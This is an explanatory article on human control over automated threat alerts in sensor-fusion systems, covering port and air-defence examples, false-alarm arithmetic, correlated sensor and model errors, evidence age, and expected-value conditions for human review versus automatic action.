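# Human control over automated threat escalation in systems that fuse sensor data

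## What fused-sensor warning systems do and where people fit in

A fused-sensor warning system combines readings from several sensors, such as radars, cameras, microphones, sonars or satellites, into one picture of what is nearby. Engineers call this step data fusion. The system raises an alarm when something in the picture looks dangerous. Armed forces use such systems for air defence and missile warning, port authorities and coast guards use them to watch harbours, and police use them to locate gunshots. An alarm can lead to a phone call, a patrol, a missile launch or a national alert. Human control concerns which steps between the first sensor reading and the response may run without a person's decision, and under what conditions.

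A small boat approaching a guarded port is one example of a threat that engineers design for. In *Port surveillance on, above and below the water*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE describes a rubber-boat attack as the base scenario for LoMA, a surveillance project in Bremerhaven, and notes that such a boat could currently come in unnoticed. Suppose the boat arrives after dark, unlit, at 25 knots. From three kilometres out, it would reach the quay in just under four minutes.

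### From detection to action

Each sensor detects something different. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fusion system for ships that uses three sources, all of them also common in ports. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity and movement, but it updates slowly, its signal can drop out, and vessels that don't transmit don't appear in its data. Radar detects vessels whether or not they transmit, but waves and weather disturb it and its accuracy falls with distance. A camera shows what a vessel looks like but doesn't directly measure its speed or position.

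The boat in the example carries no transponder, so it enters the system as a radar echo and as a warm patch on an infrared camera. If the echo is weak, filtering software can discard it as sea clutter before any operator sees it. Engineers on SECTRONIC, a European port-security project that began in 2008, concluded that standard navigation radars lack key features for detecting small targets, according to the *Final Report Summary* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service.

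The software next works out which readings belong to the same object, a step that engineers call association. Its output is a track: a running record of one object's position, speed and identity. Liu and colleagues compare every radar contact with every AIS report and divide each difference by the error they expect in it:

D = √[(Δlatitude/0.005)² + (Δlongitude/0.005)² + (Δspeed/3)² + (Δcourse/3)²]

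If D exceeds 3, the software rules the pair out. It then picks the one-to-one matching with the lowest total D from the remaining pairs. If the nearest transponder belongs to a ferry 0.02 degrees of latitude (about 2.2 kilometres) from the boat, the latitude term alone makes D equal to 4, so the software continues the boat's track on radar alone, without a name. If the ferry were half as far away, on the same course and at the same speed as the boat, D would be 2, and the software could give the boat the ferry's identity if the radar had missed the ferry.

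Association affects localisation, the estimate of where the object is. When radar and AIS both report a vessel, Liu and colleagues average the two positions, giving more weight to the source with the smaller error variance. They hold the AIS variance constant at 10⁻⁸ and let the radar variance grow with the square of the distance, from a minimum of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. The radar's weight is therefore at most about 0.012 percent, and the fused position is practically the one the vessel reports about itself. If the software matched a boat to the ferry's transponder, the boat would appear on the map under the ferry's name and at the ferry's location.

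Some positions on the map are also partly forecast. If a vessel switches its transponder off, the software blends the radar reading with an extrapolation of the vessel's earlier fused track. The weight of the extrapolation decays as e^(−0.5Δt). Assuming Δt is in seconds, to match the one-second spacing of the data, the weight is 61 percent after one second, 37 percent after two and 8 percent after five.

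The software calculates a vessel's bearing from its horizontal offset in the camera image. With the camera that Liu and colleagues used, an offset of 400 pixels corresponds to about 14 degrees. The vessel's height in the frame roughly indicates its distance, because nearer vessels appear lower. The software needs both bearing and distance to match a camera image to a track, since several vessels can lie on almost the same bearing.

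Classification means deciding what kind of object the track represents. SECTRONIC relied mainly on infrared cameras for this, because the radar the project could afford had trouble separating two small boats close together. The engineers recommended one or two narrow-view cameras with enough resolution to identify gunmen at 500 metres, a distance that a boat at 25 knots covers in 39 seconds. The cameras were to turn automatically towards the radar target with the highest risk level, so the software's ranking would also determine which boat the operator could examine closely.

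Threat ranking differs from the earlier computations because no sensor measures intent. The simplest method is to mark zones on a map and flag anything that enters them. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, describes a harbour system that triggers an alarm when any vessel enters a security zone drawn by users. Another method is to learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. *SeeCoast port surveillance* (Seibert, Rhodes and colleagues, 2006) describes SeeCoast, a prototype that used this method at Coast Guard sites in Virginia.

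Military systems often score several attributes together. In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Sahni and Das (2026) rank aircraft and missiles by range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, lethality and intent. Their software scores each target by dividing its distance from a low reference profile by the sum of its distances from that profile and a high one. In their sample calculation, angle of attack carries 38 percent of the weight and intent less than 1 percent. A ballistic missile ranks first with 0.617, and the next three targets score 0.406, 0.403 and 0.400. An operator who sees only the ranking cannot tell that the second, third and fourth targets are nearly tied.

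The system issues an alert when a score crosses a threshold or a rule is met. SECTRONIC had three levels of risk, each with its own conditions, and a sensitivity setting that traded missed intruders against false alarms. The operator of such a system sees a compact summary, perhaps a symbol, a risk level and a camera view. The operator sees uncertainty from the earlier steps, such as a doubtful match between two readings, only if the designers chose to display it.

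The software may then recommend a response. In LoMA, warnings and decision aids appear on the display automatically, and security staff act on them. SECTRONIC arranged its responses against small boats in layers. Far out, the crew tracks the boat on radar and hails it by radio. Closer in, the crew uses loudspeakers and lights to warn it away, and cameras to check whether it complies. The innermost layer includes intense sound and light, a call to the authorities and incapacitating devices. The early warnings give the boat's occupants a chance to turn away if they are innocent, so a continued approach is some evidence of hostile intent.

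People make the final decisions in most of these port systems. Route Fifty's *Learning Tool Takes Some of the Load Off of Port Personnel* (2006) describes how this works in SeeCoast. The software sends an alert, an operator judges whether the activity is normal, and if it is not, officers decide whether to act. If the operator judges the activity normal, he or she tags it, and the software accepts similar activity from then on. A mistaken tag could therefore suppress alerts on later watches. Software can also help with the checking. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Feedback from the Field* describes an AI platform that detects threats, translates radio calls and takes notes for the people on watch. If a boat's crew answers a hail in a foreign language, the officer may be relying on software for both the alert and the translation used to check it.

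### The levels of the fusion model

The standard vocabulary for these steps comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US military research body whose data fusion group drew up a model in the 1980s. Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues call the model the de facto standard and list six levels in *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025). The last column of the table below reflects common practice in port systems like those above.

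| Level | In plain words | The boat | Routinely automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Source preprocessing | Clean up raw signals | Remove wave echoes from the radar data | Yes |
| 1. Object refinement | Establish what is there, where it is and how it moves | One small craft, 25 knots, heading for the quay | Yes |
| 2. Situation refinement | Relate objects to each other and to their surroundings | The craft is outside the channel and closing on a tanker | Partly: software flags anomalies, people interpret them |
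| 3. Threat refinement | Estimate what could happen next and what harm it could do | Possible attack within four minutes | Partly: software scores, people usually judge |
| 4. Process refinement | Adjust the sensors and the processing | Turn the infrared camera towards the craft | Often |
| 5. User refinement | Fit the system's output to the person using it | Show the operator the track and the camera view together | Shared between person and software |

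The levels need not run in numerical order. A system may turn its camera (level 4) to classify the boat (level 1) after first estimating the threat (level 3). Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places scene understanding in level 2, and threat assessment and possible courses of action in level 3. People remain involved at those levels as much by choice as by technical necessity, since the simulated air-defence command system of Sahni and Das assesses threats and allocates weapons "without any human intervention". The levels describe how a system arrives at an estimate and do not cover the decision to use force. An organisation can choose what human consent, if any, to require before acting on the estimate.

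### Alert escalation and conflict escalation

"Escalation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Alert escalation moves a detected item to a higher level of alarm, authority or response. For example, the boat's track changes from unnamed to suspicious, and the operator wakes the duty officer. Conflict escalation is a rise in violence between states or armed groups. A port can take a boat through every alert level, discover a lost fisherman and stand down without any violence.

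Alert escalation can nevertheless cause conflict escalation. Suppose the boat belongs to a neighbouring state's navy and has strayed across a boundary. A wrong classification raises the alert, the patrol sent in response opens fire, and the neighbour's government retaliates. Even if nobody fires, the higher alert sends patrol craft out of harbour and leads coastal batteries to switch on their targeting radars. The neighbour's sensors correctly detect both, and its own alert level rises. Each government now has real evidence of the other's military preparations, although the first alarm was an error.

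### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's place in a decision "loop", and they can be distinguished by what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the next step happens only if a person orders it. For example, a patrol boat stays at its berth until the duty officer sends it. With a human on the loop, the step happens unless a person vetoes it in time. A port's loudspeakers might broadcast a warning after twenty seconds unless the operator presses cancel. With a human out of the loop, the step happens without anyone having a chance to intervene. Systems usually discard weak radar echoes this way.

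All three examples could come from the same port on the same night, so "human in the loop" is a vague description of a whole system unless it specifies the step. Buyers of the same equipment can also use different arrangements, since SECTRONIC treated the level of operator involvement as a setting. The shipboard version ran in the background, raised an alarm under certain conditions, and did not need continuous staffing. If a system like that allowed twenty seconds for a veto and the nearest officer needed a minute to reach the terminal, the human would be out of the loop in practice, even though the manual would describe them as on the loop.

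Inattention causes different harms depending on whether a response needs human consent or goes ahead unless vetoed. If the duty officer is asleep, an attacker gets through under the first arrangement because no patrol is sent, while under the second the response goes ahead even when the target is a fisherman mistaken for a threat.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system recommends or ranks, and formally leaves the decision to a person. LoMA and SeeCoast are examples. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Legal and diplomatic discussion treats the two very differently, although they can share every component up to the trigger.

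A gun on the quay could work in two ways. In the first, the software tracks the boat, ranks it first and recommends firing, and an officer presses a button. In the second, the gun fires by itself when the boat crosses a line. When the boat is 500 metres out, the officer has 39 seconds, one camera image of a target that the software selected, and a risk level whose derivation he cannot check. If he approves every recommendation under those conditions, his gun will fire at the same boats as the automatic one.

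Even so, some difference remains, because the boat is spared if the officer says nothing, and someone has made a decision for which others can hold him responsible. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the officer has time to think, information that did not pass through the same software, and the authority to refuse. People who demand "meaningful human control" want control over force in substance as well as in form, and their demand is aimed at cases where these conditions are missing.

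### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A person placed at a step may still rely on the software more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. One form is the error of commission, which is acting on a wrong prompt. For example, the display marks a fishing boat as hostile, and the operator sends the patrol although the camera shows nets on the deck. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the operator notices a dark shape moving towards the quay, sees no alarm on the screen and lets it pass.

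Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting an automated system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who remembers one embarrassing false alarm might ignore an accurate warning from a system that is usually right, and the boat would arrive despite the warning.

Both definitions depend on how accurate the system is, so either fault is hard to recognise in a single case. An operator who follows a reliable system and has no better information has acted reasonably, even when the system is wrong. Doubting alarms that are mostly false is not aversion either, and where real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. To show either fault, an investigator needs to know how often the system is right in those conditions and what else the operator could have seen.

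## False alarms, corroboration and delay in fused data

How often an alarm is right depends on the sensors, the rule that combines their readings, and how rare real threats are. Each sensor has a detection probability, which is the chance that it flags a real threat, and a false-alarm probability, which is the chance that it flags something harmless. When real threats are rare, almost all of a sensor's alarms can be false even if it does well on both measures.

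### Thresholds

Most detectors reduce their input to one number and compare it with a threshold. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple type, the energy detector, which averages the power of the received signal over a series of samples. Noise alone sometimes pushes the average above the threshold, and a weak signal from a real object sometimes leaves it below. Lowering the threshold therefore detects more threats but also causes more false alarms from noise and clutter.

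Engineers plot the trade-off between detections and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which gives the detection probability at each false-alarm probability. The curve runs from a detector that never raises an alarm to one that always does. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so getting more detections without more false alarms requires a better sensor or additional information.

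### Rare threats and false alarms

The figures in this example are illustrative. A port tracks 100,000 contacts a year, of which 10 are hostile, so the base rate is 0.0001. Each sensor detects 95 percent of threats and falsely flags 1 percent of harmless contacts. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

share true = (detection probability × base rate) / [detection probability × base rate + false-alarm probability × (1 − base rate)]

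The same calculation is easier to follow in contacts per year. With one sensor:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 = 1,000
- Share true: 9.5 / 1,009.5 = 0.9%

About 99 in 100 alarms are false, even though the sensor classifies 99 percent of contacts correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a warning system because a switched-off sensor would score higher. It would miss only the ten hostile contacts and be correct for the other 99.99 percent.

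If the sensor's noise follows a bell curve, raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms from 1,000 to about 44 a year, and 14 percent of alarms are then true. But the sensor also misses between two and three of the ten threats each year, up from one every two years.

Software that looks for intruders on a computer network has the same problem, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still falsely flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, with a rare exception near one in a thousand. For half of the port's alarms to be true, a single sensor would need a false-alarm rate about a tenth of that exception's. Air defence crews in Iraq in 2003 also faced a low base rate, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile missiles.

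### Requiring agreement

A corroboration rule raises an alarm only if at least k of n sensors agree. Missile warning centres look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor for the same reason that a port would. If the port requires both of two sensors, and their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.0
- False alarms: 0.01 × 0.01 × 99,990 = 10.0
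- Share true: 9.0 / 19.0 = 47%

Alarms at the port fall from nearly three a day to one every 19 days. The port also misses about one threat a year, twice as many as before, because either sensor can now block an alarm.

Now suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both sensors. That cause affects 0.1 percent of harmless contacts, and each sensor falsely flags another 0.9 percent on its own:

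- False alarms: (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) × 99,990 = 108
- Share true: 9.0 / 117 = 8%

The shared cause accounts for 100 of the 108 false alarms. Adding a third sensor would not remove those 100 if the same cause also triggers it, because fusion removes false alarms only to the extent that the sensors' errors are independent.

A second alarm is much weaker evidence when the two sensors' false alarms can share a cause. Before any alarm, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from one sensor multiplies them by 0.95/0.01, or 95. A second alarm multiplies them by 95 again if it is independent, but by less than 9 with the shared cause.

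Counting votes also ignores differences in sensor quality. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, the best rule for independent yes-or-no reports adds up the logarithms of such ratios. In the port, each alarm would add 4.6 to the total and each silent sensor would subtract 3.0, while a poor sensor's report would move the total less. Counting is equivalent to this rule only when the sensors are equally good and their errors are independent. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) derives how many detectors should agree, based on their accuracy and the correlation between their decisions.

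A fixed k also gives less protection against false alarms as the number of inputs grows. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5 percent chance of matching an innocent person. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, an innocent person has a 0.0226 percent chance of being flagged, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. Doubling the indicators to 2,000 with the same threshold would, by the same formula, produce more than 80,000. Pollanen assumes that matches are independent and uses invented rates, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any particular system. An operator who sees "15 indicators matched" needs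 to know how many the software checked.

### Causes that fool several sensors

Weather and light can affect different sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light overexposed a vehicle's cameras and saturated its laser scanners together, and that safety violations became significantly more frequent. When only one sensor degraded, the software could rely on the other. But Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty, so a port could go on counting that sensor as a full vote.

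Sensors exposed to the same conditions don't always make the same mistakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some sensor pairs have completely uncorrelated errors. Bad weather hampers a camera but not radar, and stray metal objects confuse radar but not a camera. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but a camera tends to miss real objects while a laser scanner detects objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom agree on a false alarm. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensors, but doing so helps detection less under a strict rule that requires them to agree, because a camera that can't see a boat through fog can't confirm another sensor's detection of it.

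Deception is harder to deal with because the attacker chooses the cause of the error. Suppose someone broadcasts a false AIS message that places a warship near the port. A coastal receiver, a satellite receiver and a neighbouring port may all pass it on, and the display then shows three sources for one radio message. Adding radar data may not expose the fraud. Liu and colleagues' ship system gives radar almost no weight when it combines matched radar and AIS positions, so the fused position would follow the false broadcast.

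The same report can also reach a fusion centre twice without any deception. *Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) calls this "data incest". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that data streams can become dependent if they use the same map or prior assumption, or if one already contains measurements from the other. Suppose two reports of the boat's position each have a standard error of 10 metres. If they are independent, averaging them reduces the error to about 7 metres. If one is a relayed copy of the other, the error is still 10 metres, but software that treats them as independent displays about 7 metres.

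Covariance intersection is a fusion method for cases in which nobody knows how far the reports overlap. For a single coordinate, it sets the fused variance V by

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two reports and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Two reports with a variance of 100 square metres give a fused variance of 100, so a copy adds no false precision. The method is equally cautious when the reports really are independent, and it then throws away a real improvement.

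If measurements have normally distributed errors and a known common correlation ρ, k sources are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite this result in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. At ρ = 0.5, six sensors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of sensors is equivalent to more than 2.

Shao and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, telling a language model to count each source only once. They gave four models 2,976 invented cases, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that passed on three reports apiece. Each report was right 65 percent of the time. When reports from one source erred independently, two of the models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded real evidence. The instruction made a smaller model's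 answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The cases were abstract puzzles, and the prompts stated how dependent the reports were, which a port would rarely know. Even so, the results suggest that a blanket rule for discounting repeated reports can do harm.

### Software that makes the same mistakes

Separate sensors may feed classifiers that learned from the same data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that image classifiers of different designs trained on the same pictures shared more errors than classifiers of the same design trained on different pictures. A port that buys its camera software and its drone software from different firms may therefore get little independent confirmation if both firms trained their software on the same public images.

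Separate data may not be enough either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained networks with different data, designs and starting weights, and the errors of even the most diverse ones had a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though the errors remained correlated. The tests used small academic image sets, so the 0.60 may not carry over to port cameras. In the port example, the shared cause amounts to a correlation of only about 0.1, and even that does damage. At 0.60, the two-sensor rule would give about 600 false alarms a year, and only 1.5 percent of alarms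 would be true.

Language models that assess reports have similar problems. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2, given the correlation found between different models. In simulations for *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time were unanimously wrong about once in 2,000 questions when the correlation was 0.2. With independent errors, that would happen about once in 20 million questions. In such a case, a duty officer would see 14 matching assessments and no sign of an error.

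There is some dispute about what such correlations mean. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions are hard for everyone, so the measured excess agreement depends on the baseline and the questions chosen. This matters for explaining the correlation or applying it to a different task, but less for a corroboration rule, because two classifiers that both mistake the same difficult image for a weapon produce a corroborated false alarm whatever the reason.

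Testing whether the two sensors err independently takes much more data than assuming that they do. By the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use, a tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below p needs about 3/p trials without a failure. To show directly that fewer than one harmless contact in 10,000 causes a false alarm on both sensors, the port would need 30,000 contacts without a joint false alarm. If the tester could assume independence, it would be enough to show that each sensor gives a false alarm on fewer than one harmless contact in 100, which takes fewer than 400 contacts per sensor. Harmless traffic would supply 30,000 contacts in about four months. Joint misses are far harder to measure, because only ten real threats arrive each year.

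### Decision age

Agreement takes time as well, because sensors report at different intervals. Monzon Baeza (2026), in the preprint *Decision Age*, analyses how old the evidence behind an automatic decision is at the moment of the decision. When a rule requires several sensors, the evidence is as old as the oldest report that the rule needs:

Δ_R(t) = min over T in R of [max over i in T of Δᵢ(t)]

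Here Δᵢ(t) is the age of sensor i's latest report at time t, and R is the list of sensor combinations that satisfy the rule. The software finds the age of the oldest report in each combination T, and the decision age is the smallest of these values. Suppose the latest camera report is 1 second old, the radar report 2 seconds and the AIS report 9 seconds. The decision age is then 2 seconds if the rule accepts any two sensors and 9 seconds if it requires all three.

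The average has a simple form when n sensors report at the same interval P, with the same processing and transmission delay d and with unrelated timing:

mean decision age = d + Pk/(n + 1)

The latest reports then have random ages between d and d + P. On average, n random points divide that range into n + 1 equal parts, so the mean age of the k-th freshest report is d + kP/(n + 1). For six sensors with P = 7 seconds and d = 1 second, the mean age is 2 seconds for the freshest report, which is enough if any one sensor suffices, and 7 seconds for the oldest, which is needed if all must agree. Adding sensors means that decisions use fresher data under an "any sensor" rule and older data under an "all sensors" rule.

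Monzon Baeza applies the model to a port with six sources that report at different intervals: two cameras about every 1.6 seconds, hydrophones every 2.3, a radar every 3.7, a drone every 8.3 and AIS every 10. The mean decision age rises from 0.75 seconds when any one source suffices to 7.10 seconds when all six must agree. He sets the tolerance at 6.49 seconds, the time a craft at about 30 knots takes to cover 100 metres. With the same sensors and communications links throughout, the evidence is never older than that when four or fewer sources must agree, but it is too old 14 percent of the time when five must agree and 62 percent of the time when all six must.

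When five of the six sources must agree, the daylight camera almost never delays a decision. But if it fails, all five remaining sources must agree, including the slow drone and AIS, and the evidence is too old 62 percent of the time. If AIS, the slowest source, fails instead, the figure rises only to 31 percent. If the rule requires all six sources, the system cannot raise an alarm once any one of them fails.

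None of these figures comes from an operational system. Monzon Baeza took two of the six reporting intervals from public specifications and chose the others as plausible design values. His simulation agrees closely with the formulas, but it shares their assumptions, so the agreement confirms the algebra but does not show how a real port behaves. The model assumes that the sensors' timing is independent, which fails if they share a congested link. It also treats every report as a detection, but a sensor that fails to detect the boat on one pass adds another full interval to the wait.

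### Agreement against time for review

Combining the illustrative port with Monzon Baeza's timings shows the benefits and drawbacks of a stricter rule. The false-alarm and miss figures below assume six sensors with the same 95 percent detection and 1 percent false-alarm probabilities as before. The shared cause makes all six give wrong readings.

| Sensors that must agree | False alarms a year, independent errors | False alarms a year, one in ten shared | Threats missed a year | Mean decision age | Evidence older than 6.49 s |
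|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5,900 | 5,400 | 0 | 0.75 s | 0% |
| 3 of 6 | 2 | 101 | 0 | 1.57 s | 0% |
| 5 of 6 | 0 | 100 | 0.3 | 4.22 s | 14% |
| 6 of 6 | 0 | 100 | 2.6 | 7.10 s | 62% |

With sensors this good, requiring more than three to agree makes the evidence older and misses more threats while removing almost no false alarms. The choice is harder with poor sensors. If each sensor falsely flagged 10 percent of harmless contacts, independently of the others, a three-of-six rule would give about 1,600 false alarms a year and a five-of-six rule about 6. An engineer would then have a strong reason to choose the stricter rule, but each second of waiting for the slower sensors would leave a person one second less to check the alarm.

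The effect of this delay depends on distance and on the slowest sensor. For the boat at 25 knots, a delay of seven seconds uses about 3 percent of the time left at three kilometres and 18 percent at 500 metres. If the rule also needed an image from a drone that passed every two minutes, the image would be at least a minute old on average, which is a quarter of the time left even at three kilometres.

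Monzon Baeza suggests displaying the age of the evidence as a fraction of the tolerance, because otherwise a four-minute-old track symbol looks the same as a two-second-old one. He also suggests that authority delegated to a machine could lapse when the evidence passes a set age, and leaves that limit to policymakers.

A port can also use different rules for different steps. One sensor's alarm could turn the camera and alert the operator, while sending a patrol could require agreement between sensors. The operator could look while the slower reports came in, but would receive nearly three alarms a day from that sensor, about 99 in 100 of them false.

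## When waiting for a human decision pays

An operator who checks an alarm acts as another detector. The operator accepts some false alarms, rejects some true ones, and takes time that the response may need. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. Their method compares how often each misses a failure or reports one that isn't there, and weights those errors by the harm they cause and by the prior probability of a failure. The same approach can show when a person should check an alarm before the system acts on it.

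### The review condition

Suppose a system has raised an alarm and can either act at once or wait for a person's approval. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p: the chance that the alarm is true
- r: the share of false alarms that the person rejects
- a: the share of true alarms that the person wrongly rejects
- d: the chance that the delay defeats the response to a true alarm that the person approves
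- F: the cost of acting on a false alarm
- M: the cost of a missed threat
- c: the cost of the review itself

If a timely response always works, a system that acts at once loses only through false alarms, and its expected loss is (1 − p)F. With review, the expected loss has three parts:

- False alarms that the person approves: (1 − p)(1 − r)F
- True alarms that the person rejects or approves too late: p[a + (1 − a)d]M
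- The review itself: c

Review is better when these add up to less than (1 − p)F, which simplifies to

(1 − p)·r·F > p·[a + (1 − a)·d]·M + c

The left side is the harm the person prevents by rejecting false alarms. The right side is the harm from rejecting or delaying true alarms, plus the effort of checking.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the cost of delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. In this model, that cost is p(1 − a)dM. Some studies of human review, such as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), assume a perfect reviewer. With r = 1, a = 0 and no delay, the condition becomes (1 − p)F > c, so a free review could never do worse than automatic action. The case for automatic action therefore depends on how fallible, slow or expensive the reviewer is.

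### Two illustrative cases

The figures in both cases are invented. The reviewer rejects 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of true ones, and checking itself causes no loss (r = 0.9, a = 0.1, c = 0). In the quiet port, 8 percent of alarms are true, the same share as under the two-sensor rule when the sensors have a common cause of error. In the missile raid, 95 percent are true. The last column shows the same raid with a reviewer who relies too much on the software.

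| | Quiet port | Missile raid | Raid, over-reliant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Loss that review prevents | 0.828F | 0.045F | 0.015F |
| Loss that review adds | 0.0116M | 0.608M | 0.608M |
| Review beats automatic action if | F > 0.014M | F > 13.5M | F > 40.5M |

If a wrongful action and a missed threat are equally harmful, human review is much better in the port. In the raid, automatic fire is better unless a wrongful shot does more than about 13.5 times as much harm as a missed threat.

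If ten rockets arrived together, the crew had 20 seconds, and one officer needed five seconds per rocket, he could clear four in time. He would be too late for the other six, so d would be 0.6.

Over-reliance raises the break-even figure in the raid to about 40. An over-reliant officer would probably also reject fewer true alarms, but lowering *a* to 0.03 only reduces the figure to about 39, because most of the loss comes from delay.

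A longer check may raise both r and d. If F equals M, a port operator should make a longer check that raises r by one percentage point as long as it raises d by less than about 13 points. In the raid, the limit on the increase in d is 0.06 points.

The condition compares review only with automatic action, but a system can also ignore an alarm. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that, with an error-free reviewer and suitable losses for each outcome, the policy with the lowest expected loss dismisses cases automatically when the probability of a threat is low, acts automatically when it is high, and sends the rest to a person. Reviewer errors narrow the range in which review is best. In the port with F = M, the expected loss is 0.08M from ignoring every alarm and 0.104M from reviewing them, so review is worthwhile only if a missed threat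 is at least 1.35 times as harmful as a wrongful action. With the over-reliant officer in the raid, asking for his approval is never the best option. Automatic fire has the lowest expected loss until a wrongful shot is 19 times as harmful as a missed threat, and beyond that holding fire is better. The useful decision is therefore whether to switch the weapon on.

### Different answers along the chain

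The port result means that automatic action is better once a missed threat does more than about 71 times as much harm as a wrongful action. Turning a camera towards empty water wastes a few seconds of camera time, and a successful attack on a tanker does far more than 71 times as much harm. Mistakes in estimating a contact's position or highlighting it on the operator's screen are just as easy to correct. With a single sensor, when only 0.9 percent of alarms are true, the threshold rises to about 650, but the ratio of harms for these steps is still well above it.

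Sending a patrol has a greater downside, since it takes a crew away from the rest of the harbour. Firing may kill a family out fishing, which nobody can reverse. F may then be close to M or above it, and the condition favours a human decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best when errors have different consequences. It would therefore be a mistake for a port to let software take any action whenever its confidence is above 90 percent.

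Military practice has followed a similar division. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reviewed automated functions for gathering and processing intelligence and found that most generally did not need direct supervision, because they were not safety-critical. Threat assessment in defensive systems was one of two exceptions, because of its connection to the use of force.

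An alert can be reversed with little harm only while it stays inside the system, since a public warning can cause panic and visible preparations can alarm a neighbouring state. Even internal alerts take up people's attention. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when review time is limited, the best policy is to send people the cases where their review is expected to reduce losses the most. In a port, that would usually mean reviewing decisions to fire before decisions to send a patrol, and both before camera movements.

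### Consent, veto and advance permission

A designer can give a person control in several ways. The review condition describes a system where every engagement waits for a person's consent.

A veto with a countdown adds another quantity, v, the chance that the person finishes checking before time runs out. The person then stops a share vr of false alarms and va of true ones. If the countdown runs while the gun is still turning and aiming, it adds no delay, and a free veto beats unsupervised fire when

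(1 − p)·v·r·F > p·v·a·M

The break-even figure in the raid is F = 2.1M however rarely the officer finishes in time, because v cancels. But v still determines how many wrongful shots the veto prevents. An officer with time to check one target in ten would prevent only 9 percent of them.

Operators of the Sea Sparrow ship-defence missile had a form of veto. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the missile's automatic fire control as "manned only to intervene" and gives a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, classify the French Crotale NG as having a time-restricted veto too. But the description they quote mentions only an option to override the software's choice of sensor, which doesn't establish that the operator can stop a shot. They compiled the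 catalogue from open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and caution that they can't be sure of the systems' exact capabilities.

A person can give permission in advance by deciding where, when and against what a system may fire. This can make alarms more reliable without better sensors. If the port closed an area to ordinary traffic so that only ten harmless contacts remained there for every hostile one, about 90 percent of a single sensor's alarms would be true, compared with 0.9 percent in the open port. Restricting fire to objects with nobody aboard would also lower F.

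The German MANTIS gun system combines advance permission with a veto, according to Watts and Bode. Operators assess the air situation and decide whether to activate the system. Once activated, it engages targets automatically, but the operators can quickly shut it down if it picks the wrong target or the situation changes.

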